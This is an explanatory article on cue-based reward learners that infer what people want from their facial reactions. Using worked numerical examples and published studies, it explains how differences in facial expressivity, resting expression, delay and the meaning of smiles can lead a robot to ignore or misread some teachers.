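# Differences in facial expressivity and whose feedback a robot learns from

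## Robots that learn from faces, and how faces differ

Some robots and software agents learn what people want by watching their faces. For example, if a household robot puts a mug in the wrong cupboard and its owner winces, the software counts the wince as evidence against that cupboard. People tend to react to a machine when they care how it does, so giving it this information takes no extra effort. A system that infers a person's wishes from unprompted signals like these is a cue-based reward learner, and anyone whose reactions it learns from is its teacher, whether or not they mean to teach.

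People differ in facial expressivity, which is how much their faces move in response to events, whatever they feel. They also differ in when they react and in what their facial movements mean. A robot that interprets every face the same way may therefore give too little weight to some teachers' wishes and mistake other teachers' annoyance for pleasure.

### What a reward is

In machine learning, a reward is a number that the agent, the program that acts, receives after each action. The agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. Usually it maximises a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions.

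Programmers normally write the reward function in advance. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that this is very hard for some tasks, but that a person may still be able to judge a performance they could neither specify nor carry out themselves, just as a sports coach can correct an athlete without matching the athlete's skill. An agent can therefore learn from evaluative feedback, a signal of how good or bad a person finds what the agent just did, instead of a written reward function.

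People usually give evaluative feedback by pressing a button. This works, but *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people press the button often early in training and very rarely after that. Researchers are interested in faces because they keep reacting when button presses become rare.

### From the camera to a belief about what the person wants

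*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest account of the whole process of learning from faces. The researchers filmed people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined the viewers' pay. Other systems differ in the details, but most share the early steps.

A camera records the teacher's face, in this case at 30 images a second. Software finds the face in each image and turns it into a list of numbers. Some of the numbers describe action units, which are visible facial movements with assigned numbers, such as AU12, the lip-corner pull of a smile. Others give the position and angle of the head. Cui and colleagues subtracted a running average from the head measurements so that a teacher sitting to the left of the camera would not be mistaken for someone turning away. They then extracted the frequencies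 of the remaining movement to capture nods and shakes.

A single image contains little information, so the system uses a stretch of time around an event. Reactions in the taxi recordings were most likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. They can begin before the event because people see a crash coming. Any window that runs past the event makes the estimate a little late.

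The reaction mapping is the learned function that then turns this stretch of facial movement into an estimate of approval or reward. Cui and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings where they already knew the reward for every event. The network output a probability for each possible reward. They gave it no information about the task so that they could reuse it on a different one. As a result, the network cannot distinguish a frown at the robot from a frown caused by an itchy nose. A pooled model is a single reaction mapping that engineers fit to many people's data and apply unchanged to everyone.

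In the last step, the robot updates its belief about what its owner wants. Suppose it considers it equally likely that the owner wants mugs on the shelf or in the dishwasher. It puts a mug on the shelf, and the reaction mapping gives approval a probability of 0.6 and disapproval 0.4. The robot multiplies the old probability of the shelf by 0.6 and that of the dishwasher by 0.4, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probability of the shelf is now 0.6. A second reaction like the first raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Throughout, the robot acts on whichever candidate is currently more likely, so the owner's facial reactions gradually change what it does.

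Many systems don't take that last step. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that uses the teacher's face only to detect its own mistakes. Software continuously classifies the teacher's facial action units. If more than half of a four-second window looks like a response to an error, and the arm has moved within the last three seconds, the arm pauses and asks how the task is going. If the person replies that all is well, the system becomes less sensitive for a while. The system caught every error that its 14 users reported noticing, though in an assembly task more of the detections came from users' spoken reports than from their faces and stray remarks.

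A program with no body can also learn from its teacher's face. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a language model receives the transcript of a long conversation, the listener's single rating from the end, and a text description of the listener's expressions, gaze and nods at each turn. The model splits the rating into a reward for each utterance, and those rewards are used to train a dialogue agent.

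*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public competition, suggests that software does not yet read people it hasn't seen before very well. In one task, models had to tell from webcam video whether a viewer was watching a failure or an uneventful clip, and all nine test viewers were new to the models. The organisers' own model mostly answered "failure" and scored 0.502 on macro F1 (an average, over both kinds of clip, of a measure that penalises misses and false alarms), barely above chance. In a second task, models had to tell whether viewers expected a scene to end badly, and the organisers' model scored 0.564 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organisers' model in at least one task. The labels in the first task are a little unfair because they record what was on the screen and not whether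 it bothered the viewer, so a model can be marked wrong when a viewer watches a failure without reacting.

### Action units

The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, breaks any expression down into action units. AU4 lowers the brow, AU6 raises the cheeks, and AU12 pulls the lip corners up and back. The codes describe only movement, which makes them good input for a learner. The reaction mapping can then determine whether a lowered brow means displeasure or concentration.

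Human coders grade each movement from A, a trace, to E, the most that this particular person's face can do. Software has to work without a measure of that personal maximum. It can detect whether an action unit is present, estimate its intensity on a scale from 0 to 5, or do both. According to the comparison in *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the older OpenFace 2.0, LibreFace and the OpenAHBU toolkit do both, while Py-Feat only detects. OpenFace 3.0 (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to run live on ordinary hardware, dropped intensity. A yes-or-no output doesn't distinguish a broad grin from a moderate smile, and it may miss a faint smile entirely, so a builder who upgrades for speed can lose the measurements that would show how strongly each teacher reacts.

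### Spontaneous and posed expressions

Laboratory studies distinguish spontaneous expressions, which are reactions to events, from posed ones, which people make on request. *Mismatching Expressions* notes that people also put on expressions deliberately all the time in everyday life, for example when they smile politely at someone who is talking.

*The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Facial Movements* found that the corners of the mouth travelled further and faster in posed smiles than in spontaneous ones, and *The portrait of Dorian Gray* also found that posed smiles were larger and faster. In the Dorian Gray experiments, posing changed the upper part of the face too, which casts some doubt on the older rule of thumb that wrinkles at the corners of the eyes reveal a genuine smile.

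Li and colleagues had 561 museum visitors train a game character by pressing keys, and told some of them that their faces would count as well, although only the keys did. Those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, which became better predictors of which key they pressed. So a system can work well when its teachers know they are performing and do worse when they forget about the camera. Cui and colleagues mention a related weakness in software trained on acted expressions, which can miss the small movements, some shorter than half a second, that are common in natural reactions.

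### A simple model, and five ways teachers differ

A short formula helps to keep the differences between teachers apart:

x = b + g·v + noise

Here x is the score that the software gives a person's face after an event. It could be the intensity of AU12 minus the intensity of AU4, so that smiles raise it and frowns lower it. The teacher's evaluation, v, is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. The resting level, b, is the score when nothing has happened, and the gain, g, is how far the score moves for a given strength of approval or disapproval. The noise is everything in the score unrelated to the evaluation. It averages zero and has spread σ. Over many events, the average score is b + g after things the teacher likes and b − g after things the teacher dislikes. The midpoint of these two averages is b, and the gap between them is 2g.

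Faces differ in their resting level. A man with a low brow and a mouth that turns down slightly at the corners looks cross even when he is relaxed. Software that scores his face from the image may register a frown before the robot has done anything, in which case his resting level, b, is below zero.

Two sisters unwrap the same present and are equally pleased with it, but one beams while the other lifts a corner of her mouth. Both have the same v, but the sister who beams has a much larger gain, g.

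Someone who chews gum and chats to a friend while the robot works has a noisy face, because it moves constantly and hardly any of the movement concerns the robot. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) found a lot of this noise in *Signal or 'Noise'*, which recorded 49 customers of a coffee-making robot left in a university hallway for about three weeks. Customers smiled and talked in response to the robot, but also in response to companions, passers-by and phones. Groups produced 4.18 irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with 0.10 for people on their own, which suggests that σ depends on the situation as much as on the person.

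The formula doesn't include delay, because delay concerns when to measure x. If the robot forgets the coffee capsule, one customer might gasp immediately, while another might not notice until they are handed a cup of hot water. Something like the second case happened in the hallway. Customers took an average of 18.8 seconds to react visibly or audibly after they could first have noticed an error, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, so some reactions came very late. A window that closes 3.6 seconds after the event, which suited people with money at stake on a taxi, would miss many of these reactions.

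The fifth difference is in which facial movements go with which evaluations. Some people laugh when things go wrong. Customers smiled at 60% of the coffee robot's errors, and in 62% of all visits they also smiled outside errors. These percentages have different bases and can't be compared directly, but smiles did little to separate good moments from bad. Grimaces were a better sign of errors, appearing at 21% of them and never at other times. Cui and colleagues also found that smiles were common and did not track good or bad events, while frowning brows tended to go with bad ones.

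In the formula, a teacher who smiles at mistakes has a negative g on any score that counts smiling as approval. A teacher who shows displeasure through a movement that the score leaves out has a g near zero, however annoyed they are. This can easily happen, since the list of action units that Cui and colleagues took from OpenFace 2.0 includes tightening the lips (AU23) but not the closely related movement of pressing them together (AU24). Some of the coffee robot's customers froze, and stillness is hard for a movement detector to pick up.

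This analysis simplifies real reactions, which express more than approval and disapproval. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), 41 people fetched items with help from a robotic crash cart (a hospital trolley of emergency supplies) that was made to fail. They reported less confusion and more frustration as the failures went on, so one person's reaction to the same mistake may well change within a session. Expectations matter too. Some of the coffee robot's returning customers reacted visibly when it got a step right that it had previously got wrong. A single value of g may also not be enough to describe someone who smiles readily but almost never frowns.

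Even so, the five differences are enough to raise practical questions for anyone who has to build or judge such a learner about whose reactions will count for less than they should, whose it will get wrong, and what a builder can do about either problem. Cui and colleagues expected a pooled model to be generally useful, a person-specific one to work better, and any particular model to serve some populations better than others, depending on who was in the training data.

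## How a learner comes to underweight or misread a teacher

The example below shows how a robot can serve a teacher badly even when its camera works perfectly. The teachers and their numbers are fictional. The example uses the formula x = b + g·v + noise and assumes that the noise is normally distributed.

Teacher A has an expressive face, with b = 0, g = 2 and σ = 1. Teacher B's face looks slightly cross at rest and doesn't move much, with b = −0.5, g = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. They have identical feelings about everything the robot does.

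### One rule for two faces

The robot applies a fixed rule to both teachers. It counts a score above 1 as approval, a score below −1 as disapproval, and anything in between as no feedback. Real systems have used similar rules. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) trained a small robot car in a maze by counting a happy face as +1 and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one as −1.

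When A approves, the score averages 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The cut-off of 1 is one σ below that average, so with a normal curve the rule reads A's approval correctly 84.1% of the time. When B approves, the score averages −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. Both cut-offs are two σ away, so the rule reads B's approval as approval only 2.3% of the time, and as disapproval equally often. When B disapproves, the average is −1, exactly on the cut-off, so the rule reads B's disapproval correctly half the time.

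| | Counts as approval | No feedback | Counts as disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 84.1% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| A disapproves | 0.1% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
| B approves | 2.3% | 95.4% | 2.3% |
| B disapproves | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Suppose the robot does 100 things that please both teachers and 100 things that annoy them both. It records about 84 approvals and 84 disapprovals from A, but about 2 approvals and 52 disapprovals from B. B therefore appears to give almost entirely negative feedback.

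Pleasing B earns the robot an average reward of zero, because the few reactions it detects cancel out, and annoying B earns it −0.5. If B likes seven in ten of the robot's actions, the robot averages 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 per action. It would do better by standing still, so it learns to do nothing even though B likes most of what it does. The same behaviour earns about 0.34 per action with A.

People with very still faces turn up in experiments. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) had 23 people teach a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta, then made the arm drop one. All 23 said they had seen the error, but two showed no visible reaction. The researchers left those two out of the training data, along with two people who reacted to nearly everything, and the finished detector missed the error for both of the still-faced participants.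 The false negative rate of zero they report for this experiment covers only the other 19.

That detector also has a cut-off. It scores each third of a second from 0 to 1 and reports an error when 11 successive scores add up to at least 6. A reaction shorter than two seconds therefore can't trigger it, however clear the reaction is.

Being with other people may also affect how much someone reacts. When the coffee robot made mistakes, Stiber and colleagues saw every member of every group react, but not everyone who came alone did. The same person could therefore be closer to A with friends and closer to B when alone.

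### Training on both teachers

The obvious reply is that the fixed rule is crude, and that engineers should collect data from both teachers and fit a model to it. Suppose they do. They begin by subtracting each teacher's resting level, which already removes one of B's disadvantages. They then estimate the evaluation as k·(x − b), with one slope k for everybody. They have equal amounts of data from A and B, and equally many approvals and disapprovals. Least squares picks the slope that makes the average squared error smallest:

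k = (g_A + g_B) / (g_A² + σ_A² + g_B² + σ_B²) = 2.5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.45

A's average approval then scores 0.91, and B's scores 0.23.

Collecting more data from people like B doesn't help much. If nine tenths of the data came from B, the slope would rise to 0.68, A's score to 1.37 and B's to 0.34. B's score stays at a quarter of A's under any single slope, because B's gain is a quarter of A's. If a robot adds up its teachers' scores, B has to approve four times to cancel one disapproval from A.

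If the engineers skip the subtraction and fit a line with an intercept, B's approval scores 0.11 and B's disapproval scores −0.33. B still looks like a complainer, even though B supplied half of the training data.

(The straight line deserves some of the blame here. A model that outputs probabilities, like the network that Cui and colleagues trained, can learn a curve. For a single teacher, the correct log-odds of approval are 2g(x − b)/σ², and g/σ² happens to be 2 for both A and B, so one S-shaped curve would suit them both once their resting levels are gone. But that is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. If B's face were as noisy as A's, with σ = 1, the curve that suits A would treat B's typical approval as 88% certain when the right figure is 62%.)

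Pooled models work for many people. Cui and colleagues trained one on 17 viewers of the taxi game and tested it live on 10 new ones. For nine of the ten, the taxi earned more than it would have by acting at random. For seven, it ended the session assigning most of its probability to a reward function that leads to the best behaviour. Each session lasted one episode, so it is hard to tell whether the taxi ignored the other three viewers, misread them, or needed more time.

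A pooled model can look better than it is when it is tested on people whose data it already has. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, filmed 25 people's reactions with a camera worn around the neck, and their error detector did especially well on new footage of people already in its data. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports success within individuals but no test on new people, so it provides little evidence of how such a model would perform on them.

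### A teacher who smiles when the robot fails

Teacher C, also fictional, has b = 0, g = −2 and σ = 1. C smiles when the robot fails and frowns in concentration when it does well. The fixed rule counts C's disapproval as approval 84.1% of the time and as disapproval 0.1% of the time.

Rescaling can't fix this, because C's resting level is already zero and dividing the score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. If the robot pleases and annoys its teachers equally often, A and C also produce exactly the same collection of scores, half scattered around 2 and half around −2. The robot then can't distinguish A from C, however much footage it has, unless somebody also records what C actually thought.

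C's feedback also spoils the training data. With equal amounts of data from A, B and C, the least-squares slope falls from 0.45 to 0.05, and the model barely responds to anyone. More plausibly, people like C are a minority. With nine teachers like A for each one like C, the slope is 0.32, and the model works passably for the teachers like A but gives C's average disapproval a score of +0.64.

People often smile and laugh at failures, as in the case of C. The coffee robot's customers laughed at 35% of its errors. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people smiled more when a robot made an error, or laughed at its faults. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

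But none of this shows that anyone smiles only at failures. Someone who smiles equally at successes and failures has a gain near zero on a score that counts smiles, and the robot will learn nothing from those smiles. This kind of ambiguity affected the pasta-box detector, whose false alarms all came from reactions to other things the robot did, such as putting an object down correctly. Frowns would not have resolved the ambiguity, because the lowered brow (AU4) was the only one of 17 action units whose intensity did not differ reliably between errors and other moments. C is probably an extreme case, but a milder version could be quite ordinary.

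### Three harms

A robot can ignore a teacher, treat a teacher as biased, or interpret a teacher's feedback as the opposite of what the teacher meant. These problems have different causes.

A robot misses most of the feedback from a teacher whose gain is too low for the robot's cut-offs. If B's face rested at zero, the fixed rule would catch about 16% of B's approvals and 16% of B's disapprovals. The remaining signal would still have the right sign, so the robot could learn from B given enough time.

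B seems biased because B's face rests at −0.5, so disapproval crosses its cut-off far more easily than approval does. Someone whose face made the same small movements but rested at +0.5, in a faint smile, would produce the opposite record, with about 52 approvals and 2 disapprovals, and would seem to like nearly everything.

A robot reads a teacher backwards when its gain for that teacher has the wrong sign, and more feedback then makes the error worse. Suppose the robot deciding where mugs go assigns a probability of 0.6 that each of C's smiles means approval. After C smiles ten times at the wrong cupboard, the robot is 98% sure that cupboard is right.

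Random mistakes are much less dangerous. The classifier on Arakawa and colleagues' robot car got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, and the car still learned its maze. If 15% of signs flip at random, the average reading keeps 70% of its strength and points the right way. (The car had other help too. It received a separate reward for reaching the goal, and it relied less on the face as training went on.)

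A simulation suggests that a robot is often better off with little feedback than with unreliable feedback. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019), one simulated robot advised another on how to wipe a table. When 75% of the advice was right, the learner did no better than learning alone, and more of this advice slightly lowered its reward. When 95% was right, it did about as well as with perfect advice. The advice consisted of instructions about what to do next, and one wrong move could end the attempt, so the exact percentages may not apply to facial reactions.

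Still, a test with real faces gave a similar result. Li and colleagues tested their model on museum visitors it had not seen in training. It identified their feedback correctly 66% of the time when they had no special instructions, and 78% of the time when they were competing and believed that their facial expressions counted. The researchers then replayed the training sessions with the model's guesses in place of the key presses. At accuracies of 66% to 73%, the game character learned only a little more than it did from random feedback. At 78% it scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 for real key presses reduced to "good" or "bad". The study compared conditions, not expressive and inexpressive people, but it suggests that reading an inexpressive face slightly less accurately could remove most of that person's influence.

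### When silence counts as consent

So far, scores between the cut-offs have counted as no feedback. A builder might instead treat them as approval, reasoning that people usually speak up when something is wrong. Some systems that read brain signals do roughly this. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes systems that have managed to learn by detecting only the brain's response to an error and otherwise assuming positive feedback or none.

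With this choice, the robot records about 148 approvals and 52 disapprovals from B over the same 200 actions. It counts about half of the actions that annoyed B as ones B liked. B used to look impossible to please and now looks easy-going, though B's expressions haven't changed. A's record changes much less, since only about 16 of A's 100 disapprovals turn into approvals. The robot would also have recorded approval from the two people who watched the pasta box fall without visibly reacting.

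How often people disapprove without showing it seems to depend on the task. People reacted with their face, voice or body to 42 of the coffee robot's 43 errors. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, participants often noticed a mistake but didn't show it. The study had 40 people talk about recipes with a robot that interrupted, made irrelevant comments, and said too much or too little. After each exchange, they pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake, and they marked 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes. Software that analysed the videos barely beat chance, although it could recognise confusion in short clips of very expressive people. Human raters found only about half of the deliberate mistakes.

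Even people who give feedback deliberately rarely use silence to signal approval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied people who used a keyboard to train an animated dog. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and stayed silent after wrong ones, so silence meant "wrong". In 93 sessions the trainer usually responded to both, and in 3 usually to neither. In only 6 did silence mean "correct". Many of the trainers had experience with real dogs, which made them more likely to favour rewards, so the imbalance may be smaller in other groups.

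Loftin and colleagues' remedy is to describe each trainer with two probabilities. μ⁺ is the probability of silence after an action the trainer thinks is correct, and μ⁻ is the probability of silence after one the trainer thinks is wrong. Under the fixed rule, B's values are 0.954 and 0.5. If approval and disapproval are equally likely beforehand, silence from B means approval with probability 0.954 / (0.954 + 0.5), or about 66%, which is only weak evidence of approval. A's two values are equal, so A's silence is not evidence of either approval or disapproval.

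A learner can also estimate these numbers as it learns. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) compared a learner that did so with one that assumed everybody responds equally often to right and wrong actions. The adaptive learner mastered the whole task in 50% of sessions and the other in 23%. The adaptive learner infers what silence means from the feedback a trainer does give, so it would have little evidence from a teacher whose expressions are rarely strong enough to cross a cut-off.

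The meaning of silence can also change during training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a sensible strategy in which the trainer praises a good action less and less as the agent adopts it. Silence late in training may therefore mean that the robot has already learned the action. If the robot records each silence as a reward of zero, its estimate of an action that its teacher once praised will gradually fall back towards zero.

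## Differences between individuals and between women and men

Teachers A and B are invented, and A's gain is four times B's. Psychologists have studied how much real people differ and whether the differences last, mostly without robots in mind.

### How researchers measure expressivity

The most direct way to measure expressivity is to film people and count their facial movements. Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024), in *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, used software to track 16 action units in recorded video calls. They computed six measures per person, including the number of movements per minute, the share of time the face was moving, and how many different movements and combinations appeared. They left out parted lips, dropped jaws and closed eyes because the software couldn't distinguish these from talking and blinking.

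Electromyography uses electrodes on the skin to record the activity of single muscles, usually the zygomaticus major, which pulls the lip corners up, and the corrugator supercilii, which lowers the brow. It can detect contractions too faint to see. Household robots are unlikely to use it, but much of the evidence on feelings and faces comes from it.

Questionnaires take much less work. The psychologists James Gross and Oliver John developed the Berkeley Expressivity Questionnaire, in which people rate how far they agree with 16 statements about themselves. It gives separate scores for how much they show positive feelings, how much they show negative feelings, and how strong their impulse to show feelings is.

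A builder has reasons to prefer footage of new owners to such a form. People's descriptions of themselves can reflect what they believe about people like them. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009), in *She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day*, note that women and men differ in their reports of emotion when beliefs about gender roles influence those reports, but not when they report their immediate responses to specific events. The questions are also about showing emotion, which isn't quite the same as moving one's face. Kavanagh and colleagues found slightly more facial movement in people who scored high on neuroticism, whereas an earlier meta-analysis had linked neuroticism to showing emotion less.

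### Whether expressivity lasts

In Kavanagh and colleagues' first study, 52 people each had a video call with a stranger who was secretly one of the researchers. The call included a neutral chat, an argument over how to split a bonus (the researcher opened by asking for 80%) and a friendly chat in which the participant had been promised more money for being likeable. People who moved their faces more in the neutral chat also tended to do so in the friendly chat (r = 0.82) and in the argument (r = 0.61). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

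The second study used recordings of 1,315 people in unscripted video calls between strangers in the United States. This time the six numbers separated into an amount score, for how much the face moved, and a variety score, for how many different things it did. Among the 640 people who had made more than one call, the amount score in one call correlated 0.74 with the average of that person's other calls, and the variety score correlated 0.59. For 115 people whose first and last calls were at least four months apart, the correlations between those two calls were 0.55 for amount and 0.36 for variety. Part of the drop occurs because the first comparison used an average over several calls, which is steadier than a single call. The person's identity accounted for 58% of the variation in the amount score, and their conversation partner's identity accounted for less than 1%.

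A correlation of 0.55 means that someone whose face moved one standard deviation more than average in the first call would, on average, be about half a standard deviation above average four months later. Expressivity is therefore a lasting trait, but a robot's measurement of its owner would be somewhat out of date after four months. The evidence comes entirely from video calls with strangers, and someone who is expressive on a call may not react much to a household appliance.

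A more serious problem with using these scores to build a learner is that they count all movement, whatever it is about, so a high score could come from a large gain, a lot of noise, or both. In their first study, Kavanagh and colleagues showed muted clips of the calls to 176 raters, who judged such things as whether the person disapproved of the 80% offer or found a joke funny. The researchers then compared these judgements with what the people in the clips had reported. The raters thought that expressive people were easier to read, but they judged them no more accurately. Only 47 people had a readability score, so the study could have missed a modest link. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more expressive face is more informative.

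In the unscripted calls, the software detected a happy expression about 40% of the time, and all the other standard emotional expressions together about 10%. In the first study, people smiled about as much during the argument as during the friendly chat, although they reported disapproving of the offer, which short-changed them. A learner that treated those smiles as approval would have misread their reaction to the offer.

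### Expressive people are better liked

Kavanagh and colleagues also found that people preferred expressive partners. In the unscripted calls, each extra unit on the amount score raised the odds of a higher liking rating by about 17%, after the researchers allowed for smiling and personality. The variety score had no clear effect.

Balabanova, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Facially Expressive People are More Popular in Newly Formed Groups*, tested whether this holds in groups. They put 254 strangers into 72 video calls of three or four people, let them talk for about five minutes, and asked them to rate one another from 0 to 100. An extra unit of expressivity, a little more than one standard deviation, went with 2.6 more points of liking. Expressivity explained about 2% of the variation in liking and 4% of the variation in perceived warmth. Expressive people did not seem more competent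 or trustworthy, and did not receive more tokens in a trust game, although they gave more away.

The study's main measure, popularity, adds the liking a person receives to the liking they give, so someone who rates everybody warmly will look popular even if nobody likes them back. The plain liking ratings don't have this problem, and they give a result in the same direction.

These effects are small and none involves a machine, but they matter if people label the training data. An annotator is likely to feel surer about an expressive stranger than about a still-faced one, and judging by the muted clips, this confidence may not be deserved. It would be safer to ask the person in the video what they thought.

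### Whether a still face means less feeling

If B hardly reacts when the robot breaks a plate, perhaps B doesn't mind much. In that case, the robot would be right to give B's reactions less weight.

Some evidence supports this view. In *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) reviewed laboratory experiments that measured both people's feelings and their facial expressions. People who smiled more during funny films also tended to report more amusement, with typical correlations from 0.32 to 0.57. So if someone smiles one standard deviation less than average at a comedy, the best guess is that their amusement was about a third to just over half of a standard deviation below average.

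The link is much weaker for anger. Correlations between how angry people said they were and how angry they looked ranged from −0.06 to 0.35, and most were below 0.2. In one experiment, an accomplice cheated schoolchildren out of a prize, and on average only 4% of them showed an angry expression. If an owner looks calm after a plate breaks, that is therefore almost no evidence that they are calm.

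People who show little emotion may be especially hard to read when they are unhappy. In *The dissociation of emotion expression from emotion experience*, Gross et al. (2000) compared people's usual feelings with their peers' ratings of how they behaved, then filmed people watching amusing and sad films. People who felt more positive emotion also showed more of it, regardless of how expressive they generally were, but for negative emotion this was true only of generally expressive people. In the formula's terms, less expressive people seem to have a small but usable gain for amusement and a gain near zero for sadness. A robot could therefore learn what such a teacher likes from an occasional smile without ever learning what the teacher dislikes.

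Gross and his colleagues suggest that people with low expressivity actively hold back their negative expressions. Hiding a feeling is called suppression, and experiments show that it can leave the feeling intact. In *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, Gross (1998) showed a disgusting film to 120 people. He asked some to think about the film in a way that would stop them feeling anything, some to hide their feelings from an onlooker, and the rest just to watch. Both rethinking the film and hiding feelings reduced visible expression, but only rethinking reduced disgust, and hiding feelings increased bodily arousal. According to the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, other experiments found that suppression either made no difference to what people felt or increased negative feelings and reduced positive ones.

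Owners may suppress their reactions to a robot for ordinary reasons, such as having guests or being with the person who gave them the robot. Learned norms about what to show (display rules) cover many such occasions. Suppression would lower the gain while the occasion lasts, without changing what the owner wants. People differ in how well they can suppress their expressions. When the researcher in Kavanagh and colleagues' calls tried to make participants move their faces, the more expressive ones found it harder to keep still.

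But suppression can't be the whole explanation for still faces. Reisenzein and colleagues concluded that neither inhibition nor weak emotion explains why people often feel an emotion without showing it. People rarely have time to decide to hide surprise, for example. Yet when experimenters arranged for people to leave the laboratory and find a strange new room where they expected something familiar, only 21% to 33% showed any given part of the textbook surprised expression, such as raised brows or widened eyes.

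### How well a face tracks its owner's feelings

The correlations so far mostly compare different people, so they mix differences in feeling with differences in expressivity and in how people use rating scales. A robot that already has data on its owner has the narrower problem of telling whether that person's face changes when their feelings change. Reisenzein and colleagues also collected correlations calculated within each person and then averaged.

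The formula x = b + g·v + noise makes these numbers easier to interpret. If approval and disapproval are equally common, the correlation within one person is

r = g / √(g² + σ²)

By this measure, A's correlation is 0.89 and B's is 0.71. A robot that knows the teacher's resting level and the sign of the gain would read a single reaction correctly 98% of the time from A and 84% of the time from B, compared with 50% by guessing. The table applies the same conversion to real correlations, but the results are only a rough guide because the experiments used graded feelings rather than simple likes and dislikes.

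| Feeling | Correlation within one person | Single reactions read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 0.56 to 0.73 | 75% to 86% |
| Other pleasant feelings | 0.04 to 0.36 | 52% to 65% |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 70% |
| Disgust | 0.04 to 0.35 | 52% to 65% |
| Sadness and displeasure | 0.10 to 0.40; 0.74 in one study | 54% to 67%; 86% |
| Anger | 0.19 | 58% |
| Fear | 0.06 to 0.11 | 52% to 54% |

B, the teacher with the inexpressive face, is about as readable as real people are when amused, and more readable than they are in most other moods. The figures for anger and fear come from a single study in which people only imagined the scenes, so real annoyance may well show more clearly. If real annoyance is no clearer, a robot would need to average about 27 independent reactions to the same kind of mistake to be as sure as it is after one reaction from B.

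Amusement shows on the face better than anything else in the table, so a camera can read it most reliably. But customers of the coffee-making robot often smiled and laughed at its errors, which makes amusement one of the least reliable guides to whether the robot did well.

### Women smile more, on average

The evidence for a difference between women and men is also strongest for smiling. In *The Contingent Smile* (2003), LaFrance, Hecht and Paluck pooled the research and found that women and girls smiled more than men and boys. The difference between the two averages was about four tenths of the standard deviation within the groups (d = 0.41).

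The gap varied a great deal with the situation, and also with culture and age. It was larger when something drew attention to how women and men are supposed to behave, when the situation gave people little guidance about how to act, and when emotion, especially negative emotion, was prominent. When people knew that someone was observing them, d was 0.46, and when they didn't, it was 0.19. Fischer and LaFrance, in *What Drives the Smile and the Tear*, likewise conclude that women smile and cry more but that the size of the difference depends on the social and emotional context. It is hard to predict how large the gap would be around a robot at home. The lack of settled norms for behaving around a robot might widen it, but forgetting about the robot's camera might narrow it.

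The difference is smaller in photographs. Fan, Lam and Li (2021), in *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression*, measured smiles in 4,800 Flickr photographs labelled "happy". Women pulled their lip corners up further than men (d = 0.165), but gender explained only 0.7% of the variation, and women and men did not differ overall in how far they raised their cheeks. However, people choose which pictures to post, and photographs labelled "happy" usually contain a smile, whether they show women or men.

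Studies that record muscle activity are less consistent than either of these. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau list several that found differences between women and men and several that found none. One found more brow activity in women but not more smiling activity, and another found the reverse.

### Movement by movement

Most of this research is about smiles, but a robot learning from people's faces will usually look at the whole face. For *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* (2017), McDuff, Kodra and colleagues recruited 2,106 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and China. Each watched ten advertisements at home while a webcam recorded their face. The researchers excluded the 12% who said they had felt uncomfortable and used software to detect five facial movements in the remaining 1,862. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the movement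 was more common in women.

| Movement | Share of videos in which it appeared | Odds ratio | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip corners pulled up, a smile (AU12) | Women 26.0%, men 19.7% | 1.43 | Longer in women |
| Inner brow raised (AU1) | Women 12.5%, men 10.4% | 1.23 | No clear difference |
| Outer brow raised (AU2) | 26.8% overall, no clear difference | 1.02 | No clear difference |
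| Lip corners pulled down (AU15) | No clear difference | 1.08 | Longer in men |
| Brow furrowed (AU4) | Women 19.3%, men 22.0% | 0.85 | Longer in men |

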